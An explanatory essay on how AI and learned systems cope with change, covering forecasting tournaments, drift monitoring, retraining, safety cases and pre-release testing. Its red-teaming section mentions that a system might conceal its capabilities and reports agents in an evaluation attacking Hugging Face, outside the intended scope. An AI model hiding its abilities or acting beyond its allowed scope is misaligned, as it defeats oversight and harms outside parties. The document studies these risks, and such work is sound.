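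Large language models have a related weakness in that more initial training can make them harder to adapt. Jacob Springer and colleagues found in 2025 that a model with a billion parameters, first trained on 3 trillion tokens, did more than 2% worse on several tests after instruction training than the same model first trained on 2.3 trillion. Forgetting is a bigger problem. When Jessy Lin and colleagues taught a model new facts in 2025 by adjusting all its parameters, its score on an older set of questions fell by 89%. The score fell by 71% with a popular method that makes smaller adjustments, and by 11% with their own method, which changes only the few memory entries most relevant to the new facts.

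So engineers can update learned systems, but each update may damage something else. Developers usually leave a language model's parameters alone between releases and let it look up recent information. Hui Dai, Ryan Teehan and Mengye Ren tested how much this helps, using questions generated from each day's news between January 2020 and December 2024. Averaged over the models, accuracy fell from 64.7% to 50.7% on true-or-false questions, where guessing would score about 50%, and from 58.3% to 51.7% on questions with four possible answers. Giving the models recent articles raised their scores, but the downward trend remained. The models tested are now old, and later ones are far better at searching for information.

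### Agents in markets and shops

Markets are a natural place to test how systems cope with change. In October 2025 the company Nof1 gave six language models $10,000 each to trade cryptocurrency contracts. After about two and a half weeks, Qwen3 Max had gained 22% and DeepSeek 5%. The other four had lost between 31% and 63%, and GPT-5 had lost the most. Each model traded only once, over a short period and with borrowed money, so the ranking is weak evidence of skill. *LiveTradeBench* (2025) tested 21 models live on shares and prediction markets for 50 days and found that models people rated highly in conversation did not reliably earn more.

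Weixian Waylon Li and colleagues (2025) tested trading strategies based on language models on two decades of prices for more than a hundred shares. Earlier studies had reported large gains over short periods with a few well-chosen shares, but most of that advantage vanished in the longer test. The strategies were too cautious when the market rose, so they earned less than simply holding the shares would have, and they took too much risk when it fell. They adapted poorly to changing regimes even though the models' training data may have covered those years, which should have helped them.

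Running a shop requires steadier attention. In a 2025 simulation by the company Andon Labs, a language model starts with $500 and runs a vending machine, ordering stock, setting prices and paying a daily fee. Claude 3.5 Sonnet finished with an average of $2,218 over five runs, compared with $844 for the one person who tried, but its worst run ended with less than $500. Models often made a small mistake, such as assuming that a delivery had arrived when it had not, and then failed to recover.

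Anthropic let a later model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, run a real shop in its office for about a month in 2025. The shop's net worth fell from $1,000 to below $800. The model sold metal cubes for less than they cost, gave discounts to almost anyone who asked and ignored an offer of $100 for drinks worth $15. Few of these mistakes came from unfamiliar conditions, since any shopkeeper knows not to sell below cost. In a second trial, with newer models and better tools, the shop mostly stopped losing money.

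Scores on a harder, year-long version of the simulation have also improved. The best result was about $5,500 in November 2025 and about $8,000 the following February. Andon Labs estimated that a good strategy could make $63,000. The simulated suppliers may cheat or go out of business, so the model has to adapt, but only to changes the designers thought of.

### People against machines at forecasting

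Forecasting tournaments allow a more direct comparison, because people and machines answer the same questions before anybody knows the answers. Metaculus, a forecasting platform, has compared its professional forecasters with teams of the best bots. A score of zero means the two groups were equally accurate, and a negative score means the bots did worse.

| Period | Bots' score against the professionals | 95% confidence interval |
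|---|---|---|
| July–September 2024 | −11.3 | −21.8 to −0.7 |
| October–December 2024 | −8.9 | −18.8 to 1.0 |
| January–March 2025 | −17.7 | −28.3 to −7.0 |
| April–June 2025 | −20.0 | −28.6 to −11.4 |

On these figures from Metaculus, the bots made no clear progress in a year. In February 2026 the professionals were still ahead, and Metaculus (2026) projected that AI would overtake them by the middle of 2027. On 5 September 2026 an AI system won a different contest, the seasonal Metaculus Cup, for the first time, against hundreds of entrants. Other AI systems came second and fifth, and people came third and fourth, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*.

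One cup is a small sample. The forecaster who writes Telling the Future works with Preseen, a company that builds such systems, and still calls these results closer to exhibition matches than to strict head-to-head contests. The Forecasting Research Institute reported in July that AI systems had probably reached parity with superforecasters on its own benchmark, ForecastBench, meaning that the data cannot show a difference between them. Lightning Rod's *AI reaches human superforecaster range* reports that in one week's ranking the median superforecaster was still first, with several AI systems within the margin of error. The human scores date from 2024 and come from different questions, so the comparison depends on how well the institute has adjusted for difficulty.

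Machines have become better at coping with change, partly because they do not need to have seen an event before if they can quickly find out about the present. Preseen's system read election results in Amharic from Ethiopian government documents for one question, and followed Vatican newsletters for another about the Pope's travels. Its developers can also hide from the system everything that happened after a certain date and have it retry an old question with different instructions, which is impossible with a person.

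Tests on old questions can mislead if the model has access to information from after the questions were asked. *AI forecasting in 2026* gives this as a reason to distrust several early claims that machines had matched people. In one, a model had an average squared error of 0.0934 on 177 old Metaculus questions, against 0.0952 for the human crowd. But the researchers had adjusted the model's probabilities after the fact and not the crowd's. Without the adjustment, the model's error was 0.0999, higher than the crowd's. Live tournaments avoid both the leaked information and the after-the-fact adjustment.

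Betting profits are harder to interpret. One of Preseen's developers turned $35 into $1.94 million in seven months on Kalshi, a prediction market. This was the sixth-best return in Kalshi's history, but with so many people betting, some of the most successful accounts will have been very lucky. FutureSearch, whose system came fifth in the Cup, reported a 6% gain on $100,000 since June. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* relays a founder's claim to be beating the stock market by 25%, and says this could be luck.

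People have a mixed record of anticipating something new, even when they have theories about it and years to revise them, as forecasts of AI progress show. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute asked superforecasters and AI experts how likely it was that an AI system would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. The superforecasters gave it 2.3% and the experts 8.6%. Two companies' systems reached that standard in July 2025. One unlikely event is weak evidence, but across four AI benchmarks the superforecasters had given the results that occurred an average probability of 9.7%, and the experts 24.6%. The institute reported in 2026 that the median expert on its current panel still appears to be substantially underestimating progress.

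### What a scored question leaves out

Forecasting tournament organisers need questions with clear answers that arrive soon. Delo's *Umetna inteligenca zdaj prekaša najboljše človeške napovedovalce* gives examples from the September Cup: whether any American state or EU country would restrict the building of data centres, whether a hantavirus outbreak would spread to at least five people who had not been on a particular ship, and what a barrel of Brent crude would cost. In Metaculus's spring tournament, 173 bots competed on 297 scored questions about events due between January and May 2026.

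For every forecasting question, somebody had already thought of the possibility and written down what would count as an answer. The oil price, like Keynes's copper price, may depend on events that no one foresaw, but a forecaster can still spread her probabilities over a range of prices and receive a score. Success at such questions is strong evidence against the view that machines cannot form useful probabilities for events without close precedents, but it concerns ambiguity more than radical uncertainty. The manufacturer might have received a sensible figure within minutes if he had asked an AI system how likely inspectors were to close his plant within a year, but the question did not occur to him.

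Even the best forecasters become less accurate as they look further ahead. Barbara Mellers and colleagues found in 2015 that superforecasters could distinguish events that would happen from those that would not as well at 300 days as ordinary forecasters could at 60. Astral Codex Ten asked FutureSearch's system whether the rate of colds and similar infections in the United States would halve by 2040. After five minutes' research, it put the probability at 7%, on the grounds that more than 200 viruses cause colds and few people would keep using a preventive spray for a mild illness. The reasoning is plausible, but nobody can score the forecast for years, and a good record on questions that close within months does not guarantee that it is accurate.

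Decisions also require conditional forecasts, which tournaments seldom include. A government considering compulsory vaccination wants to know how many people would die with the rule and without it. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that when the Forecasting Research Institute tried such questions about a year earlier, AI systems did significantly worse than on ordinary ones. Experts there believe the systems have improved but are still behind the best superforecasters. Even a correct conditional forecast may mislead. For example, share prices might tend to fall when a certain party wins because voters turn to that party in bad times. Keeping the party out of office would then not protect anyone's savings.

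Some companies say their AI systems can now help decide what to forecast. Toby Shevlane, a co-founder of the forecasting company Mantic, told Hürriyet Daily News in *Startups are betting on AI to predict the future* that the most advanced models can generate their own questions about the future and assign probabilities to the answers. Shevlane has an interest in this claim because he sells such a system, and a model may generate many questions but miss the one that matters. Still, a manufacturer that asked a model for fifty ways it could lose the use of a building would probably find a safety inspection on the list.

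Nobody has measured how well people foresee what will upset a plan, either. A fair test would give people and machines the same information about a business, ask each to list what could upset its plans, and check years later how much of the actual damage came from causes on their lists. The test would need a limit on the length of the lists, because a long enough list covers almost anything, and it would need many businesses, because most will meet no great surprise. The organisers would also have to decide whether a general entry such as "loss of the building" counts as foreseeing a specific cause, such as action by inspectors.

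## Deploying learned systems when the future may differ from the data

Engineers cannot list everything that could make a deployed system fail, so they also need safeguards that don't depend on predicting the cause. They can watch for falling accuracy, retrain the system, let it decline doubtful cases and limit the damage a mistake can do. How well these safeguards work depends largely on how soon someone learns that a decision was wrong and whether they can still undo it.

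### Noticing a fall in accuracy

Suppose a hospital's diagnostic model has diagnosed about 90% of patients correctly, and its accuracy drops to 85%. Among 250 patients, it would make about 25 errors before the drop and 37 or 38 after it. If the staff raise an alarm at 33 errors, they have roughly a 5% chance of a false alarm and an 80% chance of detecting the drop. With 100 patients and a similar false alarm rate, they would detect it only about half the time.

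Staff can count a system's errors only after the labels arrive. If a laboratory confirms 50 diagnoses a week, each two weeks after the patient's visit, staff need seven weeks to collect 250 confirmed diagnoses. A bank may make 250 loans in a day and then wait a year or more to learn which borrowers repay.

Nobody knows when the drop will come, so the staff have to keep checking. But if they run this test on a fresh batch every week, they have a 93% chance of at least one false alarm in a year without any change. Engineers therefore use detectors designed to run continuously. Halme and Koivunen (2026), in *Multi-stream Quickest Change Detection*, describe one of the oldest, called CUSUM (for "cumulative sum"), which comes from factory quality control. It keeps a running score and adds to it, for each case, the logarithm of how much more likely that result is after the change than before:

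error: ln(0.15/0.10) ≈ +0.405  
correct answer: ln(0.85/0.90) ≈ −0.057

The score never goes below zero. At 90% accuracy, correct answers keep lowering it, while at 85% it rises by about 0.012 per patient on average. With an alarm threshold of about 4.6, a false alarm occurs roughly once in 10,000 patients, and the detector takes about 300 patients on average to detect the drop. Making false alarms ten times as rare adds nearly 200 patients to the delay. Larger drops take fewer patients to detect. A detector set for a drop to 80% needs about 110 patients, and one set for a drop to 50% needs about 15.

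The engineers have to guess the size of the drop in advance. If accuracy falls only to 88%, a detector set for 85% will need more than a thousand patients to detect the drop, because its score still drifts downwards on average.

Some newer monitors don't need this guess. They place a series of fair bets against the claim that nothing has changed. If the claim is true, a monitor that starts with $1 has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching $20, so engineers can set the alarm at $20. *Monitoring for Shifts at Unknown Times* (2026) describes versions that rank each new observation among all the earlier ones. After a change, the new data join the earlier ones and start to look normal, which weakens the evidence. Comparing new observations with a fixed set of old data avoids this problem, but in the paper's experiments, that method's median detection delay grew about ninefold when the change came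 after 4,000 ordinary observations.

### Monitoring without labels

When labels arrive late, engineers often monitor the inputs instead. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues, 2026) points out that a change in the inputs does not show what is happening to accuracy. *When to Retrain* (Dasari, 2026) examined a collection of card payments in which 190 of 428 recorded features had shifted, yet models trained on the older payments did not consistently get worse. Accuracy can also fall while the inputs look the same, as in concept shift.

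Leest and colleagues propose recreating the observed change in old cases whose labels are known, then measuring its effect on the model. This requires finding out what caused the change. If the average recorded age of patients falls, the hospital may be treating younger people, or a software fault may be entering missing ages as zero, and each problem needs a different fix. Because the labels are old, the method cannot detect that the same symptoms now indicate a different disease.

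A monitor can raise an alarm because a system is working. *On Continuous Monitoring of Risk Violations under Unknown Shift* (2025) cites an argument that an effective model should change the world it makes predictions about. If doctors act on a model's early warnings and fewer patients become seriously ill, the hospital's data will shift.

### When to retrain

An alarm shows that something has changed, but retraining may cost more than it saves. Suppose a bank's model makes 10,000 decisions a month, each error costs $10, and each month of newer training data would lower the error rate by at most half a percentage point. A model retrained halfway through the year would then be up to three points better than the old one. It would save at most $3,000 a month, or $18,000 by the end of the year, which would justify spending $5,000 on retraining but not $50,000.

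Regol, Schwinn and colleagues (2025) report in *When to retrain a machine learning model* that retraining after every detected shift is far too frequent when retraining is expensive. Their own method forecasts how well the current model and a retrained one would perform, and accounts for the uncertainty of those forecasts when deciding whether to retrain. It did better than existing methods on seven datasets. Companies usually have only 10 or 20 past models to base such forecasts on, so the method uses simple regressions.

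Dasari compared retraining on a fixed schedule with retraining on two kinds of trigger, allowing each policy the same maximum number of retrainings. One trigger responded to a high recent error rate and the other to a statistical test for change. On artificial data, with the model frozen between retrainings, average accuracy after the change was as follows.

| Type of change | Fixed schedule | Error trigger | Statistical trigger | Never retrained |
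|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sudden | 70.3% | 61.8% | 61.4% | 48.9% |
| Gradual | 71.2% | 61.4% | 55.2% | 50.1% |
| Back and forth | 56.0% | 60.1% | 57.8% | 52.5% |

The triggers did worse because they started retraining at the wrong times. When retraining was quick, the error trigger used an average of 11.7 retrainings before the change and none after it. The statistical trigger rarely detected gradual change and left most of its retrainings unused. Triggers did better only when conditions switched back and forth, and that advantage could have been due to chance.

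The comparison is somewhat unfair to error triggers. Dasari's trigger fired when the error rate over the last 200 cases passed 27%, against a normal rate of 23.8%. The standard error of a rate measured on 200 cases is about 3 points, so chance alone would often set it off. Dasari had tuned the threshold on trial runs, which suggests that a careful engineer could easily make the same mistake. Scheduled retraining needs no threshold, but it can fail too. If retraining and installing a model takes 520 steps and retraining is scheduled every 500, the system skips every other retraining.

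None of these policies made a practical difference when the model was also updated slightly after every case. On real loan data, a model that received only these small updates was right 71.5% of the time, compared with 70.2% for one that was also retrained on schedule. Each full retraining used a small sample of recent loans and lost what the model had learned from older ones. Old data are especially valuable when conditions return. For example, a clinic can use last winter's records when winter returns. Dasari's experiments used a simple linear model and supplied every label immediately, whereas lenders wait years to learn the outcome of a real loan.

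### Declining to answer

A system can also refer unfamiliar cases to a person. An out-of-distribution detector scores how unlike the training data each input seems, and the system withholds its answer if the score is too high. A classifier trained only on cars, chairs and cows could then leave a horse unlabeled. A common score uses the classifier's confidence, but neural networks often assign high confidence to inputs unlike any in their training data.

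Fang, Li and colleagues prove in *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (2024) that no detector can learn to catch every kind of novelty. The simplest obstacle is overlap between new and familiar cases. If a new disease looks exactly like flu in 40% of the patients who have it, a detector must treat those patients the same way as the flu patients they resemble. It either refers both groups to a doctor or misses 40% of the new cases.

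Detection can fail even without overlap. The training data contain no examples of novelty, so a detector cannot learn from them how far from familiar cases to set the boundary. Fang and colleagues conclude that engineers need different detectors for different settings. *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* (2025) does give a detector that works, with enough data, if novel inputs always lie more than a fixed distance from familiar ones. A system that reads chest X-rays can therefore learn to reject a holiday photograph more easily than an X-ray of an unknown lung disease.

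Another approach is to make the system report its epistemic uncertainty, which comes from lack of knowledge, separately from its aleatoric uncertainty, which comes from chance. Suppose five separately trained models all give one patient a 50% chance of infection, but give another patient chances of 5%, 20%, 50%, 80% and 95%. The average is 50% for both patients, but the disagreement suggests much more epistemic uncertainty about the second. The models may also agree and all be wrong, since they were trained on the same records.

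Manchingal, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Epistemic Artificial Intelligence is Essential for Machine Learning Models*, repeat the objection that a single probability distribution cannot express ignorance. They want models to start from complete ignorance and reduce it only as far as the data allow, using credal sets and similar tools. In their tests on a few standard image collections, such models were more accurate than Bayesian and ensemble methods and better at recognising when a picture was unfamiliar. They had helped to develop the approach they were testing. The results are a reason to try these models, but Fang and colleagues' theorems apply to them as well.

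### Ranges with a guarantee

Conformal prediction, which Vladimir Vovk and others developed, turns any model's forecasts into ranges that contain the true value at a guaranteed rate. Suppose a property company compares its model's forecasts with the sale prices of 99 houses not used in training, and the 90th smallest error is $30,000. If the next house is like the others, its error is equally likely to have any rank among the 100 errors, so there is at least a 90% chance that it will be no larger than $30,000. The company can therefore quote each forecast plus or minus that amount. This works even if the model is poor, though the range will then be wide.

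The guarantee requires the hundred errors to be exchangeable, meaning that their joint distribution is the same in any order. Independent draws from one distribution meet this condition, but errors in a slowing market do not, because the latest ones tend to be larger. If the errors follow a bell curve around zero and a slowdown shifts them all by one standard deviation, a 90% range will contain the true price only 74% of the time.

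The 90% is also an average over all cases. If four in five of a hospital's patients are older, ranges that are right for 95% of older patients and 70% of younger ones would average 90%.

Researchers have extended the method to changing data. If only the mix of inputs changes, engineers can give more weight to past cases that resemble the new ones, provided they can estimate how the mix has changed. *WATCH* (2025) builds such weights into a betting monitor, which adapts to mild changes in the inputs and raises an alarm when they are too extreme or when the same inputs start to have different outcomes.

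In 2021 Isaac Gibbs and Emmanuel Candès proposed a method that makes no assumption about how the data change. It widens the prediction range after each miss and narrows it slightly after each success. With one choice of step size, a miss lowers the method's working error rate by 0.45 percentage points and a success raises it by 0.05, so nine successes cancel one miss. Over time the share of misses approaches the 10% target for any sequence of outcomes, even one chosen by an opponent. But the guarantee tightens slowly. With these steps, the share of misses is certain to be within 18 points of the target after 1,000 cases and within 2 points after 10,000. The method also needs prompt feedback on each outcome, and its misses may all fall in the same month.

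### Limiting the damage

All these safeguards leave a period in which the system is making more mistakes and nobody knows. A staged release limits the harm by giving a new version to a few users first. If a system makes 100,000 decisions a day and a faulty update lowers its accuracy from 90% to 85%, releasing the update to everyone causes 5,000 extra errors a day, while releasing it to 1% of users causes 50. That 1% still provides 1,000 decisions a day, which is enough to reveal the fault quickly if the labels arrive promptly.

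Rare harms can easily go undetected at such a stage. If the update causes a serious accident once in 100,000 decisions, there is a 93% chance that a week at 1% will produce none. Some effects also appear only at full scale, as when a navigation app sends every driver down the same road.

It helps to prefer actions that people can undo, such as a software update that a company can withdraw in minutes, over ones they cannot, such as giving a patient a dose of medicine. Designers can sometimes leave time to reverse an action, for example by holding large payments for a day or keeping deleted files for a month. They also need a way to do the work without the system. When the hospital in Michigan switched off its sepsis alerts, its doctors could still diagnose sepsis. Switching them off would have been a harder choice if the doctors' skills had declined.

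Human review is the most common fallback, but reviewers can only check so many cases. If a system handles 10,000 cases a day and refers 2% of them to two people who can each check 100, they can just keep up. If unfamiliar conditions raise the share to 6%, careful review matters most, but the reviewers have 600 cases a day and must rush or leave some waiting.

Reviewers also tend to follow the system's suggestions. In 2023 Thomas Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to assess mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. Inexperienced radiologists were right about 80% of the time when the suggestion was correct and 20% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82% and 46%. Asking reviewers to record their own judgment before they see the system's suggestion may reduce this effect, but it takes longer. It also doesn't help when a disease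 is missing from the training data and new to the reviewer.

### Harms that nobody has imagined

Frontier AI systems, the most capable general-purpose models, are harder to assess because their uses are so varied. *Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) compares them with new drugs. A regulator worried about liver damage knows what it looks like and mainly needs to find out how often the drug causes it. With frontier AI, the paper argues, nobody can list all the harms whose frequency needs estimating. Users find new applications after release, systems interact with one another, and a very capable system may reach its goals in ways its developers did not consider. People also tend to assume that the worst event on record is the worst that can happen, which Taleb calls the Lucretius problem.

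Carpenter and colleagues divide catastrophes into those that have happened, those that people have imagined, and those that "God alone knows". They want to move events from the last group into the second by writing detailed scenarios. Their model is an American terrorism insurance programme, which asks insurers to estimate what they would lose if, for example, a radioactive car bomb exploded at a particular corner in Atlanta. For AI, the process would work like this:

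1. An agency writes a specific scenario for a catastrophe.
2. A separate group of underwriters estimates its probability and the losses it would cause.
3. The agency adds these figures to those for events that have already happened and publishes the result.
4. It writes another scenario and repeats the process for as long as the benefit exceeds the cost.

Suppose accidents of known types happen twice a year and cost $5 million each, for an expected loss of $10 million a year. The underwriters estimate that a new scenario has a 1% chance of happening each year and would cost $2 billion, which adds $20 million to the expected annual loss. An analyst who relied only on past accidents would leave out that $20 million.

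Separating the writers from the underwriters is meant to prevent exaggeration. A vivid story can make a disaster seem likely, and underwriters who did not write it may find it easier to say the disaster is unlikely. Detailed scenarios can also show where someone could have stepped in to prevent the disaster.

The mathematics in *Dark Speculation* supports this proposal less than it appears to. Carpenter and colleagues calculate the bias of an analyst who does not speculate by comparing her estimate with the speculative one, not with the true risk. If the scenario's true expected loss is $2 million a year, the analyst who ignores it is wrong by $2 million and the underwriters by $18 million. They acknowledge that imagined disasters cannot be checked against reality and that underwriters may be too anxious. They also note that publishing scenarios could help malicious people, and that a hostile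 AI system might choose actions nobody had written about. The case for writing scenarios is strongest when they suggest cheap precautions that are useful in many situations, because that benefit does not depend on an accurate probability.

### What a test before release can show

Developers test frontier systems before release, often by asking specialists to provoke harmful behaviour, a practice called red-teaming. Provoking the behaviour proves that the system is capable of it, but a failed attempt is weaker evidence that the system is incapable, because another method might have worked. Carpenter and colleagues observe that the testers' imagination limits what they look for, and that a system might conceal what it can do.

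Even a clean result applies only to uses like those tested. As in the drug trial with no liver failure among 3,000 patients, 3,000 representative tests without serious harm put a rough upper limit of 0.1% on the rate of such harm. Suppose that 1% of real use is of a kind that nobody tested. The tests put no limit on the rate for that use, so the limit for all use rises to about 1.1%. More tests of the old kind would hardly lower it. Tests can also have unintended consequences. METR reported that, in July 2026, OpenAI agents taking part in an evaluation attacked Hugging Face, a company outside the evaluation's intended scope.

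Companies' safety frameworks usually start from a list of dangers. The 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework tracks biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity capabilities, and AI self-improvement, and sets thresholds at which the company must strengthen its safeguards. It also names some less well understood risks for further study. The European Union's 2025 code of practice for general-purpose AI specifies four risks and commits the companies that sign it to look for others. These provisions make someone responsible for extending the list, but companies cannot set thresholds for dangers that nobody has thought of yet.

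Safety cases can partly get around this problem. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Engineers have long written them for nuclear plants and oil platforms, and in 2024 Joshua Clymer and colleagues described how developers could write them for advanced AI. The developer names the outcomes it must prevent, then argues, for example, that the system cannot cause them or that outside controls would stop it. Such an argument can cover causes that nobody has listed. If a system cannot send payments, then no bug, thief or goal of its own can make it empty a bank account by sending them.

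The argument still depends on the list of outcomes and on the controls working as described. It also depends on the attitude of the people who write it. After a British Nimrod aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006, killing all fourteen people on board, an official review found that the people who prepared the aircraft's safety case had assumed it was safe anyway. Reviewers rewarded for finding gaps can counter this tendency, but they too can raise only the objections they think of.

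### Waiting or going ahead

When the evidence is this incomplete, people disagree about whether to delay. Suppose a new system would bring benefits worth 1 a month but has a 2% chance of causing an irreversible loss of 1,000. Six more months of testing would give up benefits of 6 and have a 50% chance of revealing the danger if it exists. That would avoid an expected loss of 10, so testing is worthwhile. If the chance of disaster is only 0.5%, testing avoids an expected loss of 2.5, which is less than the benefits given up. The break-even point is a 1.2% chance of disaster, and nobody has a well-founded estimate precise enough to tell whether the actual chance is above or below that.

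Supporters of precaution reply that a developer who waits unnecessarily can still release the system later, but one who causes a catastrophe cannot undo it. Carpenter and colleagues cite a 2024 economic model by Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman in which society should adopt a technology more slowly when a disaster would do more damage.

Critics answer that delay can also cause irreversible harm, since a patient may die waiting for a treatment. If one developer waits, a less careful one may go ahead. Some dangers also appear only in use, so further testing may not reveal them. Carpenter and colleagues add that an imagined end of the world should not automatically lead to the strictest rules.

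The history of drug regulation offers some support both for and against delaying deployment. In 1960 Frances Kelsey, a reviewer at the US Food and Drug Administration, refused to approve thalidomide without better evidence that it was safe. She came to suspect that it damaged nerves. Her refusal kept the drug off the American market until doctors abroad discovered that it also harmed unborn children, so the delay protected Americans from a danger that nobody had foreseen. But the delay worked because other countries were already using the drug. If every country had waited without testing for birth defects, the delay would only have postponed the discovery.

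The United States tightened its rules for approving new drugs in 1962. In 1973, the economist Sam Peltzman argued that the change had more than halved the number of new drugs, and that patients had lost more from missing treatments than they had gained in safety. His estimate is open to dispute, partly because no one can count the people an unsold drug would have harmed.

A staged release can reduce the disagreement by producing evidence before most people have access. It helps much less if the first stage could cause a catastrophe or if nobody can reverse it. Once a developer has published a model's weights (the numbers that make it work), anyone may have a copy, so withdrawing the original changes little.
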